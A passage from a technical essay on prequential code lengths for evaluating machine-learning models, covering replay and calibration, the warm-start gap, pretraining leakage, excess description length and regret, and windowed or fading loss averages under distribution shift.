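15. Output $L$, the prequential code length.

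The smoothed weights are useful because individual gradient steps are noisy, and an average over recent steps usually predicts better than the latest weights.

Bornschein and colleagues call line 5 forward calibration. A classifier produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a positive $c$ never changes which class comes first, but a $c$ below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Suppose a two-class network always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.982 but is right only 90% of the time. With $c=0.55$, that probability becomes 0.90 and the average loss drops from 0.42 to 0.33 nats, although the network makes the same mistakes.

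In the block methods, Bornschein and colleagues instead fitted $c$ on a tenth of the data seen so far, which they held out from training. Forward calibration needs no held-out data, because the model has not yet trained on a new item when it arrives. It also adds almost no computation, because line 3 has already done most of what it needs. By itself, it shortened the codes by 2 to 3% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

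In-order replay has another benefit when the network also receives the most recent labelled examples as input, as in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki, 2024). It supplies each replayed example along with its original neighbours, which a random buffer would separate. On an artificial stream whose classes got new labels at each of many change points, the network did poorly on the first 20 or so tasks and then learned to pick up each new labelling from a few examples. Without replay, it usually failed to learn this.

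### How batch size delays learning

A real implementation runs these lines on batches of, say, 128 items and scores each batch before training on it, so the learner can't use the first item of a batch to predict the second.

This matters little on stationary data. A network that starts by assigning equal probability to every class loses about 3,500 nats on its first batch of 512 ImageNet photographs, out of a total of around two million.

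The delay increases the loss more after a change point. When the coin's probability of landing 1 drops from 0.8 to 0.2, a learner that still believes in 0.8 loses 1.2 extra bits per toss. With batches of 128, about 64 tosses on average follow the change within the same batch, so the learner loses about 77 bits before it trains on any toss from after the change. With batches of 8, it loses about 5. If learning the new probability then takes ten updates, those updates require 1,280 tosses with the larger batch and 80 with the smaller.

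Extra replay steps don't fix this if the learner replays all earlier items equally often. If the change comes at item 500,000, then a thousand items later only 0.2% of the replayed items come from after it. Bornschein and colleagues found that almost uniform replay gave the shortest codes on shuffled data, while replay that strongly favoured recent items worked much better on a chronological stream of geotagged photographs. For the photographs, they also used a batch size of 128, instead of the 512 they used on ImageNet, so that the network could adapt faster.

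Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, can also let later inputs affect a prediction. In training mode, it rescales the network's internal values using averages over the current batch, which can include inputs that come later in the stream. The evaluator can avoid this by using averages stored from earlier batches.

### Code lengths for image datasets

Bornschein and colleagues tested these methods in 2022 on five image datasets: MNIST, its extension with handwritten letters (EMNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They shuffled each dataset into one fixed order, so the results show how the estimators behave on stationary data. They ran each method 250 times (100 times on ImageNet) with randomly chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, batch size and amount of replay. They also varied the network's width and counted the arithmetic operations in each run, so they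 could compare the shortest codes that each method reached for a given amount of computation, over a roughly 100-fold range.

Replay streams gave the shortest codes over almost the whole range. The table shows the best results, in nats, for some of the networks tested, alongside earlier figures for the same or a similar network.

| Dataset | Network | Labels with no model | Earlier result | Replay streams, 2022 |
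|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 138,000 | 2,800 | 2,100 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG++ | 115,000 | 31,400 | 22,100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 230,000 | none given | 87,000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 8.85 million | 3.32 million | 2.21 million |

The earlier figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from Blier and Ollivier, and the earlier ImageNet figure comes from a 2020 paper by Bornschein and two co-authors.

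On CIFAR-10, replay streams improve on Blier and Ollivier's best result by 8%. The 30% improvement is relative to their plain block code, which took 31,400 nats (45,300 bits), while their switching code took 24,000 nats (34,600 bits). Much of the gain also comes from how the network is built and trained. Without forward calibration, label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty) and weight standardisation (rescaling the weights of each filter), the replay-stream code took 32,400 nats, slightly more than the old block code. Adding weight standardisation alone reduced it to 26,400 nats.

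The improvement is more convincing on ImageNet. Even without forward calibration or label smoothing, replay streams gave a description length of 2.33 million nats, compared with 3.32 million before.

### The exception and the warm-start gap

On CIFAR-100, block-wise training from scratch gave the shortest codes when Bornschein and colleagues allowed a lot of computation. Their regret plots show that a fine-tuned network predicts about as well as the replay-stream learner just after each block boundary, while a network trained from scratch predicts better. Further hyperparameter searches didn't remove the difference. They conjecture that the cause is the warm-start gap, the tendency of a network to generalise worse if it starts from weights learned on part of the data.

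Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, demonstrated the gap with a simple experiment. They trained an 18-layer network on a random half of a dataset until it converged, and then on the whole dataset. They trained another copy on the whole dataset from random weights. With the Adam optimiser, the accuracies on held-out images were:

| Dataset | Random start | Warm start |
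|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Both halves came from the same distribution, and on CIFAR-10 both networks fitted the training data equally well, so neither drift nor a failure to fit the new images caused the gap. Logistic regression, which has a single best solution, showed almost no gap. In another experiment the data arrived 1,000 images at a time, and the gap grew as more arrived. Some hyperparameter settings closed the gap, but then the warm-started network took as long to train as a new one and kept little of what it had learned before.

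Ash and Adams's remedy is to shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little noise whenever new data arrive, so that $\theta\leftarrow\lambda\theta+\text{noise}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They observed that new examples otherwise produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, and this step makes the gradients more similar in size.

On a similar test, *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that shrinking and perturbing the weights, or resetting the last layer, sometimes gave a large network higher accuracy than starting from random weights. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) write that incrementally trained models still often generalise worse than ones trained from scratch. Before each new portion of data, their method replaces every weight matrix with an approximation of the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and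 of unit length. This added less than 1% to the training time and beat both plain continued training and earlier reset methods on image, language and control tasks. I expect such methods to shorten prequential codes too, but good accuracy after one restart doesn't establish that.

The gap affects how we should interpret a code length. A learner that updates continually is always warm-started, so its code length includes the extra loss from warm-starting at every step. That is appropriate if the deployed system will also learn continually. If engineers plan to retrain it from scratch every week, the code length understates how well the system would perform, and the block code with newly initialized networks is a better guide.

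### What the total leaves out

A complete description would also charge for the method that Alice and Bob share beforehand, including the architecture and hyperparameters:

$$L(\text{method})+L_{\text{preq}}(\text{data})$$

The CIFAR-10 code of 22,100 nats is about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. Many training scripts are longer, so the claim that a network compresses these labels to 4 kilobytes assumes that the receiver already has the software.

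Comparing two methods is safer, because the parts of their descriptions that they share cancel out and only the difference matters. Weight standardisation, for example, saved about 5,900 nats on CIFAR-10, or roughly a kilobyte, and a few lines of code can describe it.

A learning algorithm can also contain any amount of prior knowledge about the task, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* points out, and the code length doesn't count that knowledge. For example, convolutional networks assume that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Building in this assumption without counting it is legitimate if the designers knew it before they saw the data. But researchers have been testing designs on CIFAR-10 since 2009, so today's architectures are partly the result of a long search on that dataset.

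The total doesn't charge for computation either, which is why Bornschein and colleagues had to report it separately.

### Tuning on the same stream

If we report only the lowest total from many runs on the same data, the guarantee that no code fixed in advance can save many bits on random data, except by luck, no longer holds. For example, suppose a network's random seed determines its guesses for the eight photographs labelled by coin tosses, and those guesses are confident and arbitrary. If we try 1,000 seeds, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets all eight labels right. Its total is close to 0 bits, although there is nothing to learn.

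The guarantee holds again if the code length includes the bits needed to specify the chosen seed. Specifying one of 1,000 seeds takes 10 bits, which is more than the 8 bits needed to send the labels with no model.

For long sequences, encoding the choice of hyperparameters usually adds very little to the code length. Identifying the best of 250 runs takes 8 bits, or 5.5 nats. If someone adjusts the settings by hand after looking at earlier results, there is no fixed list of runs, but writing down six settings to three digits each still takes only about 60 bits. Manual tuning shortened the ImageNet code for ResNet-50 from 2.21 million nats to 1.93 million, a reduction thousands of times larger than the code length of the settings.

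Including the choice of settings in the code length makes the code valid, but a learner could not have achieved this result in a single pass, because the settings were tuned on the whole stream. A learner could get almost the same total in one pass by running all 250 configurations at once and forecasting with a Bayesian mixture of them. The mixture loses at most about 5.5 nats against the best configuration, but it takes 250 times the computation.

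This matters more when the source changes. The best amount of recent data to replay depends on how fast the source will change, and the best restart date depends on when it will change. Tuning these settings on the full stream therefore uses information about the future, and with many restarts the settings also take many bits to describe. One can instead choose the settings on an early part of the stream and keep them, but the score then includes any extra loss if the later part behaves differently.

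### Pretrained starting weights

The code length excludes the starting weights, so it doesn't count what a pretrained network has already learned, and comparing that network with a randomly initialised one is uneven. The exclusion suits Donoway and colleagues' question of how much a pretrained model has to learn from a fine-tuning dataset.

A code that uses pretrained weights is valid if the weights were fixed before the data existed, but not if the pretraining data included part of the stream, because the weights may then store the answers. The CIFAR-10 labels take 166,000 bits to encode without a model, which would fit in about 5,200 weights of 32 bits each.

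Suppose a stream has 1,000 coin-toss labels, and 100 of them were in the pretraining data. A network that memorised those 100 and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the others needs about 900 bits. A code fixed before the labels were drawn would save 100 bits or more with probability at most $2^{-100}$. Scoring each label before training on it does not prevent this, because the leak happened before the first step.

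Pretraining on the later part of a changing stream is particularly damaging to the evaluation. In the example where the rule reverses on day 51, no forecaster that uses only past data can predict the first reversed outcome. A network pretrained on days 51 to 100 might have learned both the new rule and the date it starts. Its score would then not worsen at the change point, which is where we most want to know how a learner behaves.

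### What a later test set does not cure

The obvious precaution is to score pretrained models only on data that appeared after their release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, comparing 13 time-series forecasters, six of them pretrained, on seven groups of series covering Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates. Every forecast started from 1 January 2026, after all the pretrained models had been released, so no model could have memorised the outcomes.

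The pretrained models won on five of the seven groups. Theta, a simple classical method, ranked first on electricity, and the comparison found no difference between any of the methods on exchange rates, including one that just repeats past values. The pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly Wikipedia page views, with 28% lower error than the best classical method. Wikipedia page views up to late 2023 make up most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, one of the pretrained models.

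Perhaps Wikipedia series suit pretrained models in general. To check this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked only the pretrained models on the same series, so that the difficulty of a series affected all of them equally. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. The effect is modest and rests on one model family and one matching domain. They call it an association, not a demonstrated mechanism, which seems right to me because TimesFM could be better on Wikipedia series for other reasons.

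This kind of familiarity doesn't break the coding guarantee, because the developers fixed the weights before the outcomes existed, but it does limit what we can infer. A low total on 2026 page views is good evidence of how well the model will predict page views, but weaker evidence of how quickly it would learn an unfamiliar kind of series. Starting the evaluation later can't separate the two. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that benchmarks should also hold out whole domains, but this requires developers to disclose their training data, which many describe only in summary.

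## Separating what was learned from what was unpredictable

Two learners can reach the same code length, one because it can't fully predict the labels and the other because it had to learn the rule behind them. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label says whether a secret subset of the positions contains an odd or an even number of ones. Learner A never sees the string but gets a hint that matches the label 90% of the time, so it loses 0.47 bits per label on average, however many labels it has seen. Learner B sees the string and keeps a list of every subset that still fits the data. Each informative label takes 1 bit to encode and halves the list. After 100 of them, only one subset remains, and B predicts every later label with certainty.

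After 213 labels, both totals are about 100 bits. A's total comes entirely from noise, while B's comes entirely from loss incurred while learning. The next thousand labels will add about 469 bits to A's total and nothing to B's.

### The area under the loss curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, use a similar example to compare ways of preparing data for a learner. They plot the expected loss on a new item against the number of items the learner has trained on. The expected prequential total is the area under this curve. A's curve is a flat line at 0.47 bits. B's curve stays at 1 bit for about 100 items and then drops to zero. Most learners' curves fall quickly at first and then level off, so the area splits into two parts:

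$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t = n f+\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\ell_t-f)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at step $t$ and $f$ is the floor, the level at which the curve flattens out. The first part is loss due to noise, and the second is the extra loss incurred while learning.

The accuracy of this split depends on the estimate of the floor. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the final loss as the floor and the area between the loss curve and this floor as a heuristic estimate of how much structure a model has extracted from data. They also tried a more rigorous method, in which a second network learns from data that the first one generates. The area was typically larger than the rigorous estimate, although the two often ranked datasets in a similar order. One likely reason the area was larger is that a slow learner accumulates more loss than a fast one, even if both reach the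 same final model.

The floor also depends on how much the learner can compute. A cryptographic generator can stretch a 128-bit key into a million bits that no feasible program can tell apart from coin tosses. Someone with unlimited computing power could find the key, so the sequence contains at most 128 bits of real uncertainty. Any practical learner still loses about one bit per item, or a million bits in total. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers with limited computing time, such data count almost entirely as noise. "Unpredictable" therefore means unpredictable for this kind of learner, and a better one may find structure in what looked like the floor.

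### Three models with the same test loss

Held-out testing measures only the right-hand end of the curve. Bornschein and colleagues show what this misses with an experiment on MNIST digits. They built each image from three random digits, one each in the red, green and blue channels. The label was always the red digit, so the other two were distractions. They trained three versions of a small convolutional network, one on the red channel only, one on red and green, and one on all three.

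With 100,000 training examples, held-out loss did not clearly favour any version, because each had seen enough data to learn to ignore the irrelevant channels. The prequential code lengths, however, favoured the red-only network by about 300 nats. Almost all of that difference arose in roughly the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning which channels mattered. After that the three curves were nearly parallel.

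Averaged over the whole sequence, 300 nats is only 0.003 nats per image, a difference that would be hard to detect on a held-out test. But a Bayesian who began with equal odds on the three versions would now favour red-only by a factor of about $e^{300}$. Bornschein and colleagues picked the best of 50 hyperparameter settings for each version, but identifying the chosen setting takes only about 4 nats. They got the same ranking with two other architectures.

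Someone who wants to classify more images from the same source after training on 100,000 of them can use any of the three networks. The code length is more useful for finding out which inputs the label depends on, or for choosing a network that must learn from little data.

Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021), in *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, explain the effect with a simpler case. Variable A influences B, and B influences C, and each has five possible values. Knowing B is enough to predict A. A table that also uses C has 100 free probabilities instead of 20, and it predicts worse until it has seen about 1,000 data points. Testing at 50 to 200 points would reveal the difference, but the tester would have to know that range in advance, and it can differ between variables. The running sum includes the difference wherever it occurred. In this experiment,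 models that connected every variable to every other ended up more than 50 nats behind the true one, though by then they predicted about as well.

### Subtracting the best achievable loss

Whitney and colleagues object that code lengths depend on how many examples the dataset happens to contain. They compared three descriptions of MNIST images: the raw pixels, features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and features from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) trained on MNIST. With 60 labels, the autoencoder's features gave the shortest code, at 94 nats, compared with 123 for the CIFAR features and 147 for the pixels. With 31,936 labels, the CIFAR features gave by far the shortest code, at 2,165 nats, compared with 4,898 for the autoencoder's features and 5,002 for the pixels.

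Their alternative is surplus description length, which subtracts the lowest achievable loss $H$ at every step and continues for ever:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\left[L(i)-H\right]$$

$L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ items. Whitney and colleagues describe the sum of excess losses as bounded, but for many ordinary models it isn't. For example, a coin forecaster's excess loss after $i$ tosses is about $1/(2i)$ nats, and the sum of those terms grows without limit.

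Their practical version avoids this problem. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above $H$, and the sum includes only the loss above $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\left(0,\,L(i)-\varepsilon\right)$$

This gives the number of extra nats it takes to reach a predictor that is good enough. For the coin, it is roughly 1.7 nats with a tolerance of 0.01 nats above the floor, and roughly 2.9 with a tolerance of 0.001. This number no longer depends on the length of the dataset, but it does depend on the tolerance.

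On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.1$ nats, the surplus was 261 nats for the CIFAR features and 1,837 for the pixels. The autoencoder's features did not reach the tolerance within 31,936 labels, so the method gave only a lower bound of 1,705 nats. With 60 labels it gave only lower bounds for all three, which is sensible when there is too little data to judge.

The definition assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. To estimate the sum from finite data, Whitney and colleagues also assume that the expected loss never rises as the learner sees more examples.

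### Subtracting the final model's test loss

Nobody knows $H$ for real data. Donoway and colleagues therefore replace it with the test loss of the model at the end of training. They call the result excess description length:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

The excess should be small relative to the improvement when fine-tuning brings out an ability a language model already had, and large when it teaches the model a new one. In reported experiments, randomly shuffling the labels reduced the excess to nearly zero. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand made the target task look like one it could already do.

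Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is non-negative on average if the training and test items are drawn independently from the same distribution and no training step raises, on average, the expected loss on new data. Training far past the point of lowest test loss breaks the second condition, and the excess can then be negative. The excess cannot exceed the surplus measured against the best loss the model class allows, because the final model's test loss is at least that high.

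The excess can also be zero while learning is under way. After 50 labels, learner B has lost 50 bits and ruled out all but $2^{50}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible subsets, but it still can't predict the next label better than a coin toss. Its test loss is 1 bit per label, so its excess is $50-50=0$. After 213 labels the excess is 100 bits. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar pattern for tasks with many separate components, where the excess grows faster as the learner gets close to having seen all of them.

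### Subtracting the final model's training loss

Yang and colleagues subtract the loss of the final model on the training data instead:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t-n\,L_{\text{train}}$$

The prequential regret $R$ measures the learner's loss relative to its own final model, not the best predictor in hindsight. Its main attraction is that it needs no test set.

The memoriser that learned eight coin-toss labels shows how the measures differ. It lost 8 bits while learning them, and its final model loses nothing on the stored photographs but still loses 1 bit on each new one.

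| Learner | Code length (bits) | Surplus | Excess | Prequential regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser, 8 coin-toss labels | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Learner B, 50 labels | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Learner B, 213 labels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The surplus here is measured against the lowest achievable loss on the labels seen so far. The regret counts everything the learner has stored, including the eight labels that don't help predict anything else, while the excess counts only what already improves predictions on new data.

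Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, which is the number of bits needed to identify them among all the weights the same training procedure could have produced from the same inputs with other labels. The theorem requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as much probability as an observer would who knew the inputs, the weights and the training procedure, but not the labels. This condition should hold for networks that fit their training data well, but can fail for networks that underfit. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, because the distribution over possible trained weights has no usable formula.

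In these experiments, the regret per example tracked the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. The linear correlation between them was 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.9 on CIFAR-100. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap on CIFAR-10. All the networks were ResNets, and the CIFAR-10 figures exclude those with a training accuracy below 85%.

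Part of this agreement is arithmetic. Subtracting one definition from the other gives

$$\frac{R}{n}=\left(L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}\right)+\frac{\text{EDL}}{n}$$

so the regret per example already contains the gap. If a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the regret is nearly the whole code length, and the gap is nearly the test loss. The correlation then mostly says that networks that predict badly while learning also tend to predict badly at the end. This is still useful, since Yang and colleagues get the left-hand side without a test set, but it is weaker support for the idea that regret measures the complexity of the weights.

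Their bound on test error adds little to this, because the proof has to encode which of the $m+n$ examples are the $m$ training examples, and that takes too many bits. Suppose a network gets every training example right and all $n$ test examples wrong. The probability that a random split puts all the errors in the test set is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than this, so it allows a test error of 100% even when the regret is zero.

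### When the floor moves

Yang and colleagues assume that the regret is non-negative, because a model trained on all the data should fit the labels at least as well as models trained on part of it. However, three of their CIFAR-100 runs had negative regret. Those networks were small for their very strong weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) and got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right.

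On a changing stream, a learner can have negative regret because it predicted well. For the 500 zeros followed by 500 ones, the version of Laplace's rule that restarts after the change has a code length of about 28 bits. At the end, it gives a 1 a probability of 501/502 and a 0 a probability of 1/502. Encoding the whole sequence with this final model would take almost 9 bits for each of the 500 zeros and about 4,487 bits in total, so the regret is about −4,459 bits. The rule that never restarts has a regret of only 4.7 bits, although its code is 36 times as long.

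The regret is negative because the final model is the wrong comparator, since it is right only for the second half. This doesn't mean that the learner has negative complexity. The problem is worst when the same input needs different answers at different times. If the inputs showed which half an item came from, one final model could encode both halves well, and the regret could be positive again.

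The excess description length depends on where the test data come from. On a thousand later 1s, the restarted rule's final model would lose only 3 bits, giving an excess of about 25 bits. A test set with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, as a random sample of the whole stream would have, gives −4,459 bits. Donoway and colleagues list a shift between training and test data among the possible causes of an excess per example that stays away from zero as the data grow. The figure can therefore serve as a warning of such a shift, but it can't then also measure what was learned.

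When the data distribution shifts, the split between learning and noise can be wrong even if it looks plausible. Suppose a stream has 500 fair coin tosses followed by 500 ones, and a predictor using Laplace's rule restarts at the known change point. The code takes 504 bits for the tosses and 9 for the ones. Of these 513 bits, 500 are noise and 13 come from learning the two biases. But with test data from the end of the stream, the excess description length is 510 bits, because the final model has almost no loss on that data and nearly all the noise counts as learning. The prequential regret for the same run is about −1,732 bits. If the ones come first, the excess description length is −487 bits.

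The right floor for a changing stream is the loss, at each step, of a forecaster who knows the true process at that moment. Experimenters can calculate it for streams they generate themselves. Even then, not all of the excess above the floor comes from learning. For example, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.5 on a biased coin never learns, but has a positive expected excess loss on every toss.

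### Spurious features and sample size

On stationary data, the split into a one-off cost of learning and a steady loss per item can predict which features a network will rely on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats a network as if it chose the rule with the shortest total code for $N$ labels:

$$\text{bits to learn the rule}+N\times\text{bits per label afterwards}$$

A small $N$ favors a simple rule because the first term dominates, but as $N$ grows, the second term takes over and favors the most accurate rule. Neither is necessarily the rule that will still work when conditions change.

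The experiment uses images of handwritten digits, and the task is to decide whether each digit is 5 or more. The images come from two sources. High digits are usually red and low digits green in one source, and the colours are reversed in the other. A column of pixels at the edge of each image can also carry a watermark, which is a random pattern from a set unique to that image's source. A network that memorises the watermarks can identify the source and then predict the label from the colour.

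Suppose three quarters of the images come from the source where red means high, and 15% of the labels contradict the digit's shape. The learning costs in this illustration are invented:

| Rule | Bits to learn | Bits per label afterwards | Shortest code for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 10 | 0.81 | up to about 940 labels |
| Digit shape | 200 | 0.61 | about 940 to 4,600 labels |
| Colour and watermark | 3,000 | 0 | more than about 4,600 labels |

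Only the shape rule depends on what the digit looks like. If the proportions of the two sources swap, the colour rule is right only a quarter of the time, and its forecasts lose 1.6 bits per label, which is worse than guessing. The watermark rule works after the swap but fails on images from a new source, whose patterns did not appear in the earlier data. The shape rule still loses 0.61 bits per label in both cases.

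The researchers tested the two switches separately. For each feature, they estimated the learning cost from prequential code lengths on data in which only that feature was informative, using the area above the final loss, as Finzi and colleagues do. From these estimates they predicted the dataset size at which a network should change from one feature to the other. They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes and measured how far accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature among the test images. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

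This is good evidence for the trade-off, though it comes from small fully connected networks on a simple artificial task. The theory also assumes a learner relies on one set of features at a time, but in the experiments, networks moved gradually from one feature to the next and probably used some of each near a switching point. Real images contain many partly useful features that are harder to separate, so a sharp prediction may not be possible there.

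More data can therefore either help or hurt. The shortest code uses colour with 500 labels, shape with 2,000, and the watermarks with 10,000. In the red-channel experiment, the shortest code also identified the input that determined the label, but the green and blue digits were unrelated to the label. If the green digit had matched the label for the first few thousand images, a network that used it could have had the shorter code for those images, and its code length alone would not have shown that the match was temporary.

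## What a running total hides after a shift

Suppose learner A loses 0.5 bits a step for 9,000 steps and 1.0 bits a step for the next 1,000. Learner B loses 0.6 bits a step for the first 9,000 and 0.4 for the rest. A's total is 5,500 bits and B's is 5,800, so A has the better score although B now predicts much better. If nothing else changes, B catches up at step 10,500, which is 1,500 steps after the change. The wait is longer after a longer history, so if the change had come at step 90,000, B would have needed 15,000 steps to catch up.

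The total is correct, since A's code is the shorter description of these 10,000 items. But someone choosing a learner for step 10,001 wants to know how well each one predicts now. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* describes the same delay, which it calls the catch-up phenomenon, for a source that doesn't change.

### Windows and fading factors

The obvious remedy is to average only the recent losses. Gama and colleagues define two ways of doing this. A sliding window of length $w$ averages the last $w$ losses equally:

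$$P_w(i)=\frac1w\sum_{k=i-w+1}^{i}\ell_k$$

A fading factor $\alpha$, slightly below 1, shrinks the weight of every old loss at each step:

$$S_\alpha(i)=\ell_i+\alpha S_\alpha(i-1),\qquad N_\alpha(i)=1+\alpha N_\alpha(i-1),\qquad P_\alpha(i)=\frac{S_\alpha(i)}{N_\alpha(i)}$$

Both $S_\alpha$ and $N_\alpha$ start at zero, and $N_\alpha$ approaches $1/(1-\alpha)$.

At step 10,000, a window of 1,000 steps gives an average of 1.0 bits for A and 0.4 for B. With a fading factor of $\alpha=0.999$, the averages are 0.82 and 0.47, because about 37% of the weight is still on steps before the change. B ranks first from 143 steps after the change with the window, 155 with the fading factor, and 1,500 with the running total.

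A window has to store its last $w$ losses, while a fading average needs only two numbers. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that a window's average also jumps when an old burst of losses drops out of it, so a plot can show a sudden improvement when the learner hasn't changed. A fading average has no such jumps. The paper distinguishes two measures of a fading average's memory. Its horizon is $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 1,000 steps for $\alpha=0.999$, but when losses are independent, it has the same variance as a plain average of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ losses, or 1,999 for the same $\alpha$.

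On stationary data, the convergence proof by Gama and colleagues also covers estimates over a large enough window and, approximately, those that use a fading factor. Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, call the whole-stream estimate pessimistic because it includes the learner's early mistakes. After a shift it can instead be optimistic, as it is for A, whose average loss over the whole stream is 0.55 bits, about half its current loss.

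Gama and colleagues tested how quickly each average reveals a change. They used four artificial classification streams, each with one abrupt change, which came after 128,000 examples in one stream and 32,000 in the others. They ran two versions of a decision-tree learner on each stream ten times and monitored the learner's error rate with the Page–Hinkley test, a standard change detector. The test adds up how far each value exceeds the running mean plus an allowance, here 0.1, and raises an alarm when the sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. The table gives the average detection delay, in examples.

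| Error rate monitored | Shortest delay in the eight cases | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | 19,698 | change missed |
| Window of 1,000 | 725 | 3,765 |
| Window of 5,000 | 2,162 | 9,198 |
| $\alpha=0.9970$ | 486 | 3,632 |
| $\alpha=0.9994$ | 1,183 | 9,818 |

With the whole-stream error, the test missed the change in seven of the eight cases because the average responds slowly to a change. If the error rate jumps by 0.3 after 32,000 examples, the whole-stream average needs another 16,000 to rise by 0.1. With a window or a fading factor, the test raised no false alarms and missed the change only in one or two runs of a single case, when the memory was long.

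Gama and colleagues conclude that fading factors detect changes faster than windows. I think their settings explain part of this. A fading factor of 0.9970 gives an estimate only as steady as that of a window of about 670. The fairest comparison in their results is between $\alpha=0.9990$ and a window of 2,000, which are equally steady. The fading factor was faster in four of those eight cases and slower in the rest.

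They also monitored the ratio of a short-memory average to a long-memory one. This cut the delays to a few hundred examples in most cases, and the case that took 486 above averaged 264. But with some settings the test raised false alarms in up to five of ten runs, and with one setting it missed the change in all ten.

### Which of these are still code lengths

The summed loss over a window is still a code length. It equals

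$$\sum_{k=i-w+1}^{i}-\log_2 p_k(y_k)=-\log_2 P(y_{i-w+1},\dots,y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-w})$$

by the same chain rule as before, applied after the first $i-w$ items. If Alice and Bob both already have the first 9,000 items, Alice needs 1,000 bits to send the last 1,000 with learner A and 400 bits with learner B. The learners still train on everything from step 1, and only the scoring starts late. The totals for consecutive windows add up to the total for the whole stream.

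The evaluator should fix the window's starting point before looking at the losses, or else count the bits needed to specify it, as with tuned settings. Specifying one of 9,000 starting points takes about 13 bits, which is negligible next to B's 600-bit advantage but would cancel a 10-bit advantage.

A faded sum is not a code length for any data. If a forecaster gives each outcome of a fair coin probability 1/2 and the fading factor is $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the faded sum after two tosses is $1+\tfrac12=1.5$ bits for all four possible sequences. Four codewords of 1.5 bits violate Kraft's inequality, because $4\times2^{-1.5}\approx1.41$ exceeds 1. With $\alpha=0.999$, the faded sum for 10,000 fair tosses is about 1,000 bits, but no code can send them in much less than 10,000 bits on average.

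Fading still allows a fair comparison of two learners. The weights don't depend on the forecasts, so a forecaster still minimises the expected score by reporting honest probabilities. The expected difference between two learners' faded averages is the faded average of the difference between their KL divergences from the true process. But a faded average no longer measures bits sent, so the evaluator can't add the scores from separate stretches together.

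### Choosing the length

Shortening the window removes outdated losses but makes the average noisier. For error rates, Gama and colleagues calculate that the 95% margin is at most about 3 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1 point with 10,000. Log-loss can be noisier. If a coin lands 1 with probability 0.8 and the forecaster knows this, the loss on each toss is either 0.32 or 2.32 bits, with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With 100 tosses, the margin is about 0.16 bits, so a window of that length is too short to reliably detect a change of 0.1 bits. With 1,000 tosses, the margin falls to about 0.05 bits.

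Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, work out the window length that best balances drift error against noise when drift is steady. If a model's expected loss moves by at most $\Delta$ per step, drift puts the average loss over the last $k$ steps off from the current expected loss by at most $(k-1)\Delta$, and noise adds an error of order $1/\sqrt k$. The sum of the two is smallest when $k$ is of order $\Delta^{-2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that means 100 steps for a drift of 0.001 per step and 10,000 steps for a drift of 0.000001 per step.

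Nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, so their algorithm estimates both errors from the data. For each candidate length, it compares the window's average with the averages of all shorter windows. A difference too large to be noise is evidence that the longer window is out of date. The algorithm picks the length with the smallest sum of estimated staleness and noise. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the best bound for any window if the data arrive in independent batches.

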